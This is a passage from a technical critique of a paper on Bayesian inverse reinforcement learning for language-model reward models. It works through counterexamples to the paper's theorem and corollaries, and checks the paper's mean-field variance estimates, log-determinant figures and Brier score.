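For the logistic loss, the theorem compares the sets of θ whose total loss is at most some threshold η. Giving the failures more weight raises the loss and so shrinks the set, but doubling the loss on every pair would do that too. The other option, using a steeper curve for failures, does not guarantee a smaller set. The proof assumes that lowering the temperature τ always raises log(1 + e^(−Δ/τ)), where Δ is the score difference, but this is true only for negative Δ. For Δ = 1, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.13, so a pair that the reward orders correctly by a small amount becomes easier to satisfy.

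Shrinking the feasible set can increase dispersion, contrary to a corollary in the main text. Under the corollary, no measure of dispersion can rise, including the variance across runs and the distance to the true reward. But the variance of {−1, 0, 0, 1} is 0.5, and removing the two zeros leaves {−1, 1}, whose variance is 1. If the true value is 0, the average distance to it also doubles, from 0.5 to 1.

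The same thing can happen with the feasible sets that pairs produce. Suppose two pairs have feature differences of (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so the first weight must lie between the negative of the second weight and the second weight itself. If the second weight is capped at 1 to keep the set bounded, the feasible weights form a triangle with its tip at zero. A third pair, with a feature difference of (0, 1), counts as a failure and has to reach a margin of 0.5, which cuts off the tip. If the weights are spread evenly over the set, the variance of the first weight rises from 0.167 to 0.208. The paper's appendix states a weaker corollary, limited to measures such as volume and diameter that cannot grow when a set shrinks. This corollary is correct but does not cover the variance between runs.

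A bound on the norm would make the theorem more restrictive. Take the tenant's pairs A and B, with feature differences of (0, 1) and (2, −1), and suppose the weights have a norm of at most 1. Requiring only the right order, with ties allowed, permits every direction from 0 degrees, where only facts count, to 63 degrees towards politeness. A margin of 1 on pair B lowers the upper limit to 37 degrees. This excludes some rankings, but it can also exclude the right one. If the tenant values facts and polite phrases equally, her direction is at 45 degrees and her score difference for pair B is only 0.71, which is less than the required margin. If the margin were above 2, no reward would satisfy both pairs. The printed loss penalises only the norm of the correction θ_F, so the rest of the reward can grow without limit.

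### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007 for small problems. The version that Bou and colleagues use for language models combines the Bradley-Terry model with a Gaussian prior that has mean zero and variance σ₀² for each weight:

p(θ | data) ∝ exp(−‖θ‖² / 2σ₀²) · Π_n σ(α θ·d_n)

Here σ without a subscript is the logistic function, and α is a constant that sets the noise level. The most probable θ minimizes a logistic loss with a penalty on the norm. The rest of the distribution shows how far the weights could move without fitting much worse. For a feature that never differs within a pair, such as the exclamation marks, the exact distribution stays as wide as the prior, whereas a max-margin method would give only a weight of zero.

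The exact distribution is too hard to compute, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate Gaussian for each weight. This leaves out correlations between weights, which can hide the ambiguity that the method should reveal. Suppose that in each of the tenant's pairs the better letter has one more fact and one more polite phrase. The pairs tightly constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Let each weight have a prior variance of 1, and treat the exact distribution as Gaussian. If the data reduce the variance of the sum from 2 to 0.01, the variance of the difference stays at 2 and the variance of each weight is about 0.5. The best approximation with independent weights gives each weight a variance of only 0.01.

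Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant, which for independent weights is the sum of the logarithms of their variances. It fell to −196 after a single fit and to −897 after five rounds, while accuracy on pairs barely changed, from about 0.76 to 0.75. Each round ran for 3,000 steps, so if the single fit also stopped at 3,000, it may have had less time to shrink its variances. Bou and colleagues also take the lower value for the 8B model, −1,285, as a sign that larger models make the reward easier to identify. But the sum has one term per weight, and the hidden states of the smaller and larger Llama models contain 2,048 and 4,096 numbers. If the features have that width, the average per weight is −0.44 for the smaller model and −0.31 for the larger one.

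The evidence that the predicted probabilities are reliable is also incomplete, because the paper's Brier score and error rate cannot describe the same predictions on the same pairs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, and every wrongly ordered pair has a squared difference of at least 0.25. With 24.8 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, the score must be at least 0.062, but the paper reports 0.053.

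In one test, the distribution over rewards provided information that a single reward could not. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the resulting outputs. The variance of the reward detected them with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the average reward and at most 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. Because the variance closely follows distance from the training data, a simple measure of that distance might have done almost as well.

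A distribution could also help an auditor choose the next comparison to ask for, which Bou and colleagues suggest for future work. In the tenant's case, the most useful question would ask her to compare a letter with one more fact to a letter with one more polite phrase, because her answer depends on the difference between the weights. Under the exact distribution, the difference between these letters' scores has a variance of 2, which is 200 times the variance for another pair like the old ones. The approximation with independent weights gives a variance of 0.02 for both pairs, so an auditor using it would have no reason to ask the new question.
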